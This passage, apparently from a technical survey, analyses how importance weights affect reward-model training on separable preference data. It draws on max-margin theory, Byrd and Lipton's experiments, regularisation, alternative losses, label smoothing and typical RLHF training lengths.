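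A large enough network can separate preference data, meaning it ranks every training pair correctly, unless the labels conflict. Labels conflict if the same pair appears with opposite labels, or if they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The reward margins around a cycle add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Even if annotators prefer A to B only 70 per cent of the time, a single comparison of the two has one winner, and the network can give it the higher reward. Most responses in preference data appear in only one pair, so conflicts should be uncommon unless several annotators label each pair.

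### How growing margins outweigh a weight

For a linear reward, doubling the parameters doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every pair if all the margins are positive. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, when the data can be separated this way, gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero while the length of the parameter vector and every margin grow without limit. The gradient is never zero at finite parameters, because every pair pushes them at least partly in a direction that separates the data.

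Let m be the margin of a pair and w its weight. The size of the pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to w · σ(−m), and when m is large this is approximately

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log w. For example, a pair with weight 55 and margin 10 contributes as much as a pair with weight 1 and margin 6. This shift of 4 stays fixed during training, while the margins and the gaps between them keep growing.

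Suppose a reward model adds one bonus for each list in a response and another for each heading. Half the training pairs differ by one list and half by one heading, and annotators always prefer the response with the extra list or heading. The correct importance weights are equal, but the list pairs get 55 times too much weight. The table shows the two bonuses under gradient descent from zero with small steps, where training time is the number of steps times the learning rate.

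| Training time | List bonus | Heading bonus | Ratio of bonuses | Reward of two headings minus reward of one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 0.44 | 8.9 | −3.1 |
| 10 | 6.30 | 2.18 | 2.9 | −1.9 |
| 100 | 8.61 | 4.57 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.22 | 9.21 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.82 | 13.82 | 1.3 | 9.8 |

With correct weights, the two bonuses would be equal throughout training, so a response with two headings would always beat one with a single list. The weight error reverses that ranking early in training, but the correct ranking returns at about time 60. The ratio of the bonuses falls towards 1 so slowly that it would not reach 1.1 until about time 10^17.

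The absolute difference between the bonuses settles at log 55, or about 4.0, so the model still predicts that one list beats one heading 98 per cent of the time, although correct weights would give a tie. A weight error loses its influence on a comparison only if the growing part of the reward favours one response. If the two responses tie or nearly tie on that part, the error can still decide their ranking even after very long training.

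### The maximum-margin direction

Soudry and colleagues describe the growing part exactly. For a linear model on separated data, the parameters after t steps of gradient descent are

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t),

where θ̂ is the shortest parameter vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a parameter vector of fixed length, and it is also the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The theorem covers linear models without an intercept, which is the form of a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

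As margins grow, only the pairs with the smallest margins, called support vectors, still contribute noticeably to the gradient. A pair with a margin of 2 contributes about 3 times as much as a pair with a margin of 3. When the parameter vector is ten times as long, the margins are 20 and 30, and the first pair contributes 22,000 times as much as the second. The direction of θ̂ therefore depends only on the support vectors.

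*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for why weights leave this direction unchanged. Giving a pair a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change which direction maximizes the smallest margin. Weights affect the parameters only through ρ(t). Soudry and colleagues give an equation for the limit of ρ(t) when the support vectors span the data. Adding weights to that equation raises the margin of each support vector by the log of its weight, and the weights of all other pairs don't affect the limit.

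Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. For almost all data sets, the distance after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson et al., 2019) also obtains the 1/log t rate for a fixed step size, and shows that much larger steps improve it to log t/√t for linear models with an exponential loss.

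Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the length of the last layer's parameter vector doubled. Validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident about the images it still got wrong. A reward model trained this way could also rank responses better while its preference probabilities became less accurate.

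The theorem applies directly to a reward model with fixed features and a trainable last layer that can separate the pairs. It also covers some deeper networks in which only one layer is trained. When every layer of a nonlinear network is trained, the theorem is only a guide, and the optimiser also matters. In a small example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated the data but did not converge to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent.

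### Why this differs from correct specification

In a well-specified model with unlimited data, weights that don't depend on the label don't matter because the fitted probabilities are correct for every pair. On separated data, those probabilities can be badly wrong. If annotators prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and the data contain one comparison, which A won, the fitted probability climbs past 0.7 towards 1. The weights lose influence because the optimiser keeps increasing the margins, and the resulting parameter direction may not suit the new policy's responses.

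Wang and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier can be inaccurate on the target data. They consider two classes of high-dimensional points that are equally common in the target, but one is much rarer than the other in the training data. Once the imbalance is severe enough, the classifier largely ignores the rarer class and has an error of at least 1/8 on the target. With the logistic loss, correct weights can't fix this because they lead to the same classifier. A developer who sees no difference between weighted and unweighted reward models therefore can't conclude that the unweighted model is accurate for the new policy.

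Label-dependent weights also have different effects in the two cases. Doubling the weight of A's wins permanently biases a well-specified model's margin by log 2. On separated data, it also adds about log 2 to the margin, but the margin grows without limit. Separation can therefore hide the effect of a weight that would bias any fit with a finite optimum.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, ran the first broad test of fading on nonlinear networks. They trained classifiers with different weights on the two classes and measured how often each classifier chose each class. Unlike correct policy ratios, these weights depend on the label.

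The first experiment used two separable clouds of points in the plane, one with 512 points and the other a rotated and shifted copy. It trained a logistic regression and a small network with 64 hidden units for 10,000 epochs each. The importance weights moved the decision boundaries early in training, but the boundaries later converged to similar positions near the maximum-margin line.

In the main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and repeated each with nine random seeds. They counted how many images each network classified as dogs, using test images of cats and dogs, images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and random noise. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on these counts. By the end,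 the counts showed no clear relation to the weights. Test accuracy was between 80 and 85 per cent throughout.

The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 per cent of models that had the same weights but different seeds. For images from the other eight classes, the figures were 74 and 71 per cent. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds before comparing weightings, which removes much of the random variation, but they used single networks to compare seeds. The figures therefore don't show that weights matter less than seeds. With two possible labels, at least 9 of 17 models, or 53 per cent, must always agree, so 82 per cent agreement doesn't mean that the models were nearly identical.

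Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5 per cent of the training images in each class, and the weights still had little effect on how many images the networks classified as dogs. They were testing another possible explanation for the weights' small effect. Nearly every photograph of a cat or a dog has one correct label, so a flexible classifier would be well-specified, and the weights should have no effect even with unlimited data.

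This is the strongest evidence that separation, rather than correct specification, removed the effect. With 5 per cent noise, an image of a dog is labelled "dog" with probability 0.95. If cat labels have 256 times the weight, the best prediction with unlimited data gives that image a probability of only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 256), or 0.07, of being a dog. Any ratio above 19 should therefore make the classifier call every image a cat. The trained networks did not do this, because they had fitted the flipped labels too and so separated the data.

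The experiment closest to a reward model used the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, without weight decay. The share of pairs it classified as paraphrases again became similar across weightings, and accuracy ended between 78 and 85 per cent. With the more extreme weights, however, the shares took more than 100 epochs to become similar, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for 3 or 4.

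The effect of the weights also faded slowly in the other experiments, and the fading began long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. When Byrd and Lipton weighted all ten CIFAR-10 classes to correct for a change in class frequencies, the weights improved target accuracy early in training, but the benefit wore off, in some cases over as many as 200 epochs. A network that stops training soon after it separates the data may therefore still depend heavily on its importance weights.

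The same pattern appeared for cars and trucks, and also when the Adam optimiser replaced stochastic gradient descent. Adam need not converge to the usual maximum-margin direction, so the weights' loss of effect does not seem to depend on reaching that direction.

### What restored the effect of the weights

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss, kept some of the weights' effect. It stops the margins from growing indefinitely, so the shift of log w remains a substantial part of each margin. In the example with lists and headings, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² gives the following results at convergence.

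| λ | List bonus | Heading bonus | Ratio of bonuses | Reward of two headings minus reward of one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 1.63 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The weights are equally wrong in both rows, but the error reverses the ranking only with the stronger penalty. Byrd and Lipton point out that this dependence on the penalty is a problem even when the weights are correct, because the penalty controls how strongly the weights act, and the density ratio doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

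Early stopping works similarly, by ending training while the margins are still moderate. Dropout, which randomly sets hidden units to zero during training, did not preserve the effect of the importance weights. It does not penalise large parameter norms, although many practitioners use it for the same purpose as an L2 penalty.

The role of batch normalisation is less clear. This technique rescales a network's activations using statistics from each training batch. Importance weights still affected a residual network with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs, but without it the network behaved like the ordinary convolutional one. Batch normalisation limits the scale of every layer except the last, but the last layer's parameters still grew large, so Byrd and Lipton suspected that some other mechanism was involved. The effect of the importance weights also faded in BERT, which uses a related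 technique called layer normalisation, so normalisation does not always prevent fading.

Unlike weighting, removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate for the imbalance did not correct this. Discarding a pair can remove a support vector, which no positive weight can do. The masking rule, which sets very large weights to zero, can therefore change the final reward on separated data even when clipping the same weights would not. Sampling some pairs more often than others does not have this advantage over weighting, because it only repeats existing pairs.

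### What theory says about finite training

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, set out to explain these results. For a linear model on separated data, they prove that weighted gradient descent has the same limiting direction and the same 1/log t rate for any weights between 1/M and M. Up to a constant, its distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most

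(log n + D + M) / (γ* log t).

Here n is the number of pairs, and γ* is the largest value for which some parameter vector of length 1 gives every pair a margin of at least γ*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weights, scaled to sum to 1, to the coefficients that express the limiting direction as a combination of the support vectors. D is small if the weights are concentrated on the support vectors, so such weights can speed up convergence. In simulations, larger weights on pairs with small margins did so.

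For preference data, the bound is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. If log-ratios range from −5 to 5 nats, M is about 148. After a million steps log t is only about 14, so with γ* = 1 the bound exceeds 10, although two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. The weights enter the margins as log w, which suggests that extreme weights delay convergence much less than a bound proportional to M allows.

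Xu and colleagues also cover data that a linear model can only partly separate. They split the data into a largest separable subset and a remainder. In the directions that the remainder determines, the parameters converge to a finite optimum that depends on the weights. In the other directions, the parameters grow and the weights lose their effect.

A reward model with a linear last layer can be in both situations at once. Suppose annotators always prefer more headings but disagree about lists, as in the earlier example with instruction and casual prompts, and no pair differs in both features. The heading bonus then grows without limit. The list bonus converges to 0.62 with correct weights, or to 1.35 if instruction prompts get 55 times too much weight. Further training doesn't remove that error.

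For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues show that as an L2-type penalty shrinks to zero, the best fit's smallest margin relative to the length of its parameter vector approaches the same maximum for any bounded importance weights. This result requires that multiplying all the parameters by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A simple network with ReLU activations and no bias terms meets this condition, but standard transformers do not, because they use softmax attention and layer normalisation. Equal margins don't guarantee equal rewards. Soudry and colleagues note that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, so importance weights might still influence which one training reaches.

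A further result from Xu and colleagues bounds the error on the target distribution by the sum of two main terms. The first is the share of training examples whose margin is below some threshold γ, counted with the true density ratios. The second is proportional to

√(E[w²]) / (γ√n),

where w is the true density ratio, which averages 1 over the source. Since E[w²] is roughly n divided by the effective sample size, this second term is proportional to 1/(γ√n_eff). If the network separates the data, setting γ to its smallest margin makes the first term zero. The weights used in training then affect the bound only through the margin that the network has reached when training stops. A large difference between the policies still loosens the bound, because it reduces the effective sample size whether or not the developer uses weights.

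### Weights that change during training

A developer might recompute the weights as the policy changes, or raise the weights of pairs that the model currently gets wrong. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to such methods. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.

Zhai and colleagues' argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Whatever the weights, every gradient step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the outputs exactly. Any reweighting that drives the training error to zero therefore reaches the same parameters as unweighted training. In an illustration with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, unweighted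 training, fixed weights and weights that adapted to the losses all led to the same solution. Zhai and colleagues also proved a version for very wide neural networks, again with squared loss.

For a linear model with the logistic loss, they showed that training with changing importance weights leads to the maximum-margin direction if the weights converge to positive values and the inputs are linearly independent. They could not extend this result to wide networks trained without a penalty, because their proof relies on a linear approximation of the network around its initial parameters, an approximation that fails as the parameters grow without limit. The theory is therefore least complete for nonlinear networks trained with the logistic loss and no penalty, the case closest to a reward model.

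An L2 penalty on the distance from the initial parameters makes it possible to analyze wide networks and the logistic loss together. If the training loss falls below ε, the network makes the same choice as the maximum-margin linear model wherever that model's margin exceeds a constant times 1/√(−log(2ε)). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold only from 0.51 to 0.28 times the constant. A penalty can therefore preserve the effect of the weights on clear-cut pairs only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. On close pairs, the weights may still matter even when the training loss is tiny.

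### Losses that keep the weights active

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially at large margins, and this turns a multiplicative weight into an additive shift of log w. They propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin instead:

ℓ(m) = 1 / (m − (β − 1))^α for m ≥ β,

with a more familiar loss, such as a scaled logistic, below β. For a linear model on separated data, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction that minimises

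Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

among parameter vectors of length 1 that separate the data. The weights are part of this expression, so they affect the final direction however long training continues. In the example with lists and headings, α = 1 gives a permanent ratio between the bonuses of the cube root of 55, or 3.8. One list then always beats two headings.

The method is meant to preserve the effect of correct weights, but it also preserves the effect of weight errors. With the logistic loss, long enough training would have corrected the ranking in this example.

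The cube root also means that weighting by the exact density ratio may correct too little. In their setting with two unequal classes, Wang and colleagues prove that the target error is small if the weight on the smaller class is between half and twice the cube of the imbalance. If one class is ten times as common, the weight should be about 1,000 instead of 10. The guarantee tolerates an error of up to a factor of 2 in the final weight, but because the ratio is cubed, overestimating it by 26 per cent is enough to reach that limit.

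The experiments used two image data sets, with ten seeds per setting. One had ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was a small part of the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, with groups defined by hair colour and sex that ranged from 33 to 1,446 images. When training continued past 100 per cent training accuracy, weights had little effect with the usual cross-entropy loss but improved target accuracy with the new loss. Raising the weights to a power of 3/2 or 2 improved it further, and the largest gain over weighted cross-entropy was 9 per cent. Early stopping improved results with both losses. Another method designed for imbalanced data was about 2 percentage points better on cats and dogs after extensive tuning, and discarding examples from the larger groups was also a strong baseline.

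The new loss has another drawback for a reward model. Because it is not the negative log-likelihood of a Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward difference no longer estimates the log-odds of a preference. The table compares the reward differences that minimise the expected loss for a single pair. It uses the version of the loss from Wang and colleagues' experiments, with α = β = 1 and a scaled logistic loss for margins below 1.

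| True preference probability | Reward difference, logistic loss | Reward difference, polynomial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.58 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 17.7 |

A developer could convert each reward difference back to a probability with a different formula, but the differences no longer add up correctly. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly and prefer A to B, and B to C, with probability 0.9. They must then prefer A to C at odds of 81 to 1. Under the polynomial loss, the difference between A and C should be 5.05, but the differences between A and B and between B and C add up to only 3.62. No rewards can match all three differences, so a reward model that was well-specified under the logistic loss is now misspecified. Weight errors can then bias it even with unlimited data, which they would not do under the logistic loss.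 Wang and colleagues tested classification accuracy on images, so their results don't show how large this effect would be for preferences.

### Intermediate cases and language models

Between a model with unlimited data and one that separates its training set, weights keep working but may need to be stronger than the density ratio. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which only the last layer is retrained and the data are not separable. They assumed squared loss and two normally distributed classes, and looked for the weight that makes the error rates of the two classes equal. If δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, and π is the share of the smaller class, the best weight on that class is

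R + (R − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where R = (1 − π)/π.

With π = 0.2, the usual weight is R = 4, which is best when δ is close to zero. The best weight rises to 4.75 at δ = 0.08 and 7 at δ = 0.2. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal. In experiments on photographs, larger weights were also needed when there were fewer examples. A reward model with 4,096 features and 50,000 pairs has δ of about 0.08, so the correction might be modest if only its last layer is trained. The formula is for class weights and doesn't carry over directly to policy ratios, which are meant to fit a target distribution, but it shows that the exact ratio isn't always the most useful weight when data are limited.

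More recent work on language models confirms that weights can change the result of fine-tuning, but it doesn't test long training on separated data. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), Gemma 2 2B learned mathematics problems much better with weights on whole sequences than with weights on individual tokens. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), weights computed from raw gradients made the fine-tuned model worse, but weights that accounted for how the optimiser rescales gradients improved it. Both experiments used weights designed to improve training, not density ratios. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment is more direct evidence on whether the effect of weights fades, because it held the weights fixed and trained for many times the usual number of epochs.

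## Whether reward models are trained long enough for weights to fade

Importance weights lose their effect only if a network separates its training data and then keeps training. Most preference data can be separated, but developers usually train reward models for one to three epochs, which is probably too short for the weights' effect to fade.

### When preference data can be separated

Suppose we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every recorded comparison for one prompt. To give every comparison a positive margin, the reward must fall along every arrow, which is possible exactly when the arrows contain no loop. As the previous section noted, the margins around a loop cannot all be positive. Without a loop, the responses can be ordered so that every arrow points down the list, and any rewards that decrease down the list will separate the data. The shortest possible loop consists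 of two opposite labels for the same pair.

When each prompt has only one labelled pair, the labels can't form a loop, so a network that can memorise the data can always separate it, even if the underlying preferences are noisy or cyclic. Splitting one annotator's ranking of several responses into pairs never creates a loop either. Loops arise when separate judgements overlap. In the three-response cycle from an earlier section, each response beats the next with probability 0.7. If annotators label each of the three pairs once, the labels form a loop with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent of the time, they form a consistent ranking, so a reward model can separate its sample even when it is misspecified for the population.

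On a given prompt, loops keep reward differences finite only among the responses they connect, and those differences can depend on the weights. If a response outside the loops lost every comparison with the connected responses, its reward falls without limit relative to theirs.

All of this assumes that the network can give each response any reward, which a linear layer on frozen features cannot do. A classical result of Thomas Cover implies that a linear layer with 4,096 features can typically separate at most about 8,000 randomly labelled pairs. Real labels are more predictable than that, but a model that trains only its last layer usually still can't separate a large, noisy data set.

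### Class weights and pair weights

Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, giving every dog image one weight and every cat image another. A classifier with an intercept can respond by moving its threshold, which assigns more images to the favoured class. A Bradley–Terry model has no intercept and no real classes, because swapping the order of the two responses swaps the label. If a developer lists the winner first in every pair, all the pairs belong to one class, and a class weight only multiplies the loss by a constant. If software lists the responses in random order, weighting the first response's wins by 256:1 puts a large weight on a random half of the pairs, which would halve the effective sample size without favouring any kind of response.

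Weights can affect a reward model systematically only if they differ between kinds of pair, such as long and short pairs or coding and casual prompts. Even then, two kinds of pair compete only if they pull shared parameters in different directions, whereas the classes in a cat-versus-dog classifier compete for the same decision boundary. Pair weights may therefore have little effect even at the start of training, so finding that weighted and unweighted reward models end up alike doesn't by itself show that an initial effect faded.

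Two other differences suggest that weights would fade more slowly in a reward model. Byrd and Lipton's most extreme class weights had a ratio of 256, or 5.5 nats, but policy log-ratios for long responses can vary by more, and the margins have to outgrow that variation. Preference labels are also noisier. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of their labels in one experiment. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, annotators relabelled human-verified pairs without help from language models, and their labels matched the verified ones for 81 per cent of objective pairs and 76 per cent of subjective ones. A network has to memorise labels it cannot predict, which usually takes repeated passes over the data.

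### How long developers train

Byrd and Lipton trained their image classifiers for 1,000 epochs in batches of 16, or about 625,000 steps. Reward models get far less training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* ran its early experiments for one epoch in batches of 256, with a linearly decreasing learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for models with 8 billion parameters and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for smaller ones. For the final models, it used a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 10,240 pairs, so one pass over its 26 million curated pairs takes about 2,500 steps.

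*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Its developers also trained 120 Bradley–Terry models with different settings. They say reward models are usually trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, but note that several recent ones were trained for two or more. The table shows average benchmark scores from their comparison of training lengths. The Tulu data set has 270,000 pairs, and the Skywork data set, which predates the 26 million pairs above, has 80,000.

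| Base model and training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped except at the highest learning rate, and a third lowered the average score in every case. The run with three epochs at the highest rate probably came closest to memorising its data, though benchmark scores don't measure training margins. Using that model to choose the best of 16 responses gave an average score of 48.0 on other tasks, compared with 51.5 for the one-epoch version. With reinforcement learning, the scores were closer, at 60.2 and 60.7 respectively. These results give developers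 little reason to train for more than two epochs.

Some research projects train reward models for longer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In each of four rounds, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the latest policy and used a larger reward model to choose the winner. Training on the combined pairs from all rounds worked best. Importance weights would suit this data set because most of its pairs come from outdated policies. The data set is also easy to separate because it is small and few responses appear in more than one pair.

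The number of epochs is less informative for other losses. *HelpSteer2* (2024) trained its reward models for two epochs, but with squared error on ratings, which does not push margins towards infinity.

Weight decay is unlikely to preserve the effect of the importance weights in such short runs. At each step, AdamW shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a coefficient of 0.1, the total shrinkage over 2,500 steps is only about 0.075 per cent, so the margins stay moderate mainly because training ends early.

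### Overfitting after the first epoch

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that a reward model's test loss can rise after one epoch. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces this to responses that appear in few comparisons. In its example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. Annotators compare 1 with 2 a thousand times but 1 with 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between 1 and 2. The single comparison has one winner, so maximum likelihood makes the estimated gap between 1 and 3 infinite. Response 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward then chooses it.

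This data set is only partly separable. Responses 1 and 2 form a loop because each wins some of their comparisons, but only one comparison connects response 3 to the others. Weighting that comparison changes how fast the second gap grows but not its limit. Reweighting all comparisons of 1 and 2 equally doesn't change the fitted first gap, because the fitted probability still equals the observed share of wins. Importance weights therefore cannot correct the overfitting in this example.

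Zhu and colleagues also tested neural networks on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data set described earlier. They replaced its labels with random draws from a Bradley–Terry model, using rewards from a network with 6 billion parameters. Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs. Test accuracy fell less on a summarisation data set than on HH-RLHF. Because the labels were random draws, the networks had probably begun to memorise individual outcomes. They may not have separated the data, though, since test loss can start to rise while many training margins are still negative.

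During the first epoch, each batch contains pairs the network has not yet trained on, so the average update follows the gradient of the expected weighted loss, as it would with unlimited data. Even if the network could memorise every pair, these updates move it towards the best-fitting parameter for the weights in use, so the earlier results on bias and variance apply.

Zhu and colleagues calculated the effect of one gradient step when each response has its own reward and all rewards start equal. After that step, a response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. With importance weights, it is proportional to weighted wins minus weighted losses, so a comparison with 55 times too much weight has 55 times too much influence. This effect weakens with further training. In the earlier example of lists and headings, the ratio of the two bonuses starts at 55 and falls to 32 by training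 time 0.1.

Filtering can let weights fade even when no pairs are repeated. *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept about 5 million pairs whose labels agreed with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and at least one other judge. That reward model already gives all these pairs positive margins. Training on new pairs filtered this way would keep increasing the margins, just as training on repeated pairs does. Over a few thousand steps at a low learning rate, the weights would probably lose little influence this way.

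### What smoothed labels do to the weights

To prevent overfitting, Zhu and colleagues update the labels as well as the model. Each pair starts with a label of 1 for the response that won. After each epoch, the label moves towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(margin).

If annotators have compared two responses many times, the reward difference approaches the observed preference before the labels change much. With few comparisons, the labels move towards the model's initial prediction of 0.5, and the reward difference stays small. With β = 0.7, test loss on HH-RLHF kept falling after ordinary training had begun to overfit. Reinforcement learning on the smoothed reward model kept raising the true reward for longer.

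For a linear reward, the effect of smoothing on importance weights can be calculated. Let yᵢ be the current label of pair i, mᵢ its margin and xᵢ the difference between its feature vectors, with the original winner first. If α is the step size for the parameters, then in the limit of small steps

dθ/dt = α Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − σ(mᵢ)) xᵢ

dyᵢ/dt = −β (yᵢ − σ(mᵢ)).

The same difference, yᵢ − σ(mᵢ), drives both equations, so θ + (α/β) Σ wᵢ yᵢ xᵢ stays constant. Training starts with θ = 0 and every label at 1, and it settles when each label equals the model's prediction. At that point,

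(β/α) θ = Σ wᵢ (1 − σ(mᵢ)) xᵢ.

The minimum of the weighted logistic loss with an L2 penalty of (β/2α)‖θ‖² satisfies the same condition, so iterative smoothing preserves the effect of the weights exactly as that penalty would. In the lists-and-headings example, β/α = 0.1 gives the same bonuses as a penalty of 0.1, so the weight error permanently reverses the ranking. For nonlinear networks, the calculation is only a guide.

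Zhu and colleagues state that the only stationary point of their algorithm gives all responses equal rewards. This does not seem true of the algorithm as written, because all the gradients are zero once every label equals the model's prediction, whatever the rewards are. Their explanation of why smoothing treats frequent and rare comparisons differently does not depend on this claim.

They also tried keeping the original labels and weighting each pair by the model's confidence. In preliminary experiments, this variant overfitted and performed worse than smoothing.

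Soft labels that stay fixed can instead make the weights matter permanently. If every winner has a label of 0.9, a network can match an isolated pair exactly with a margin of 2.2, and the pair's weight then no longer matters. But suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. Matching the first two labels requires a margin of 4.4 between A and C, while matching the third requires 2.2. The original labels were separable, but no rewards can match all three soft labels, so the weights continue to affect the fit. With equal weights, the margin between A and B is 1.63. If that comparison gets 55 times the weight of each of the others, the margin rises to 2.18.

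### Which training regimes keep the weights active

The table shows whether weight errors are likely to affect the final reward under each kind of training. The size of the effect still depends on misspecification and the amount of data.

| Training regime | Do weight errors still act? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch with noisy labels | Yes, strongly | Inference from training on new pairs |
| One epoch with labels filtered by a reward model | Yes, perhaps less strongly | Inference |
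| Two or three epochs at a low learning rate | Probably, but less strongly | Inference from classifier experiments |
| Five or more epochs on a few thousand pairs | Uncertain | Depends on the training margins |
| Hundreds of epochs without a penalty | Very little, if the network separates the data | Measured for class weights in classifiers |
| Long training with an L2 penalty that limits the margins | Yes, permanently | Theory, and experiments on classifiers |
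| Iterative label smoothing | Yes, permanently | Derivation for linear rewards |
| Last layer only, with data it cannot separate | Yes, for features on which labels conflict | Theory |

The closest evidence on whether weights fade within two or three epochs is Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, in which the effect of the most extreme class weights took more than 100 epochs to fade. Their optimiser and learning rate differed from those used for reward models, so the number of epochs does not carry over directly. Still, for the effect to fade within three epochs, typical reward-model training would have to remove it dozens of times faster.

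It is harder to judge whether five epochs on a few thousand pairs is long enough for the weights to fade. A small data set is easy to memorise, but a network can separate it and still have margins of only 2 or 3. If the log weights vary by 2 or 3 nats, errors in them can change which responses the model prefers.

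## Experiments that weight preference pairs by policy ratios

Developers usually train reward models so briefly that importance weights should still affect them. Ackermann and colleagues developed a training method called off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), which uses such weights. It produces clearly better policies than standard training, but its weights in the language-model experiments are so close to 1 that they may explain little of the gain. Three related methods apply weights to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

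### The claim of inconsistency

The best-fitting parameter generally depends on which policy generated the pairs. Ackermann and colleagues therefore argue that, after the first policy update, a reward model fitted to the old policy's pairs is inconsistent for the current policy, meaning that its estimate does not converge to the right value however many pairs are collected. The policy gradient computed from that reward model is then generally inconsistent too.

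The argument depends on the earlier premise that the network cannot represent the true human reward. The theory also assumes that human labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, so misfit can come only from the network's limited capacity.

They also bound the extra target loss that comes from omitting the weights. The bound is the sum of two terms:

(target loss − source loss, at the unweighted fit) + (source loss − target loss, at the best target fit).

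They state that both terms are positive whenever the policies differ, but this is not true in general. With a well-specified model and unlimited data, both fits are the same, so the terms cancel. For example, if the loss is 0.65 on target pairs and 0.60 on source pairs, the terms are 0.05 and −0.05. Even when the sum is positive, it is only an upper limit on the harm from omitting the weights.

### An error bound that grows with the largest weight

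For the weighted fit, Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the target loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most

4W · R(N) + W · C · √((2/N) log(2/δ)).

Here N is the number of pairs, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on a pair. R(N) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model's margins can match random signs on N pairs. Weighting can make the loss up to W times larger and steeper, so both terms grow in proportion to W.

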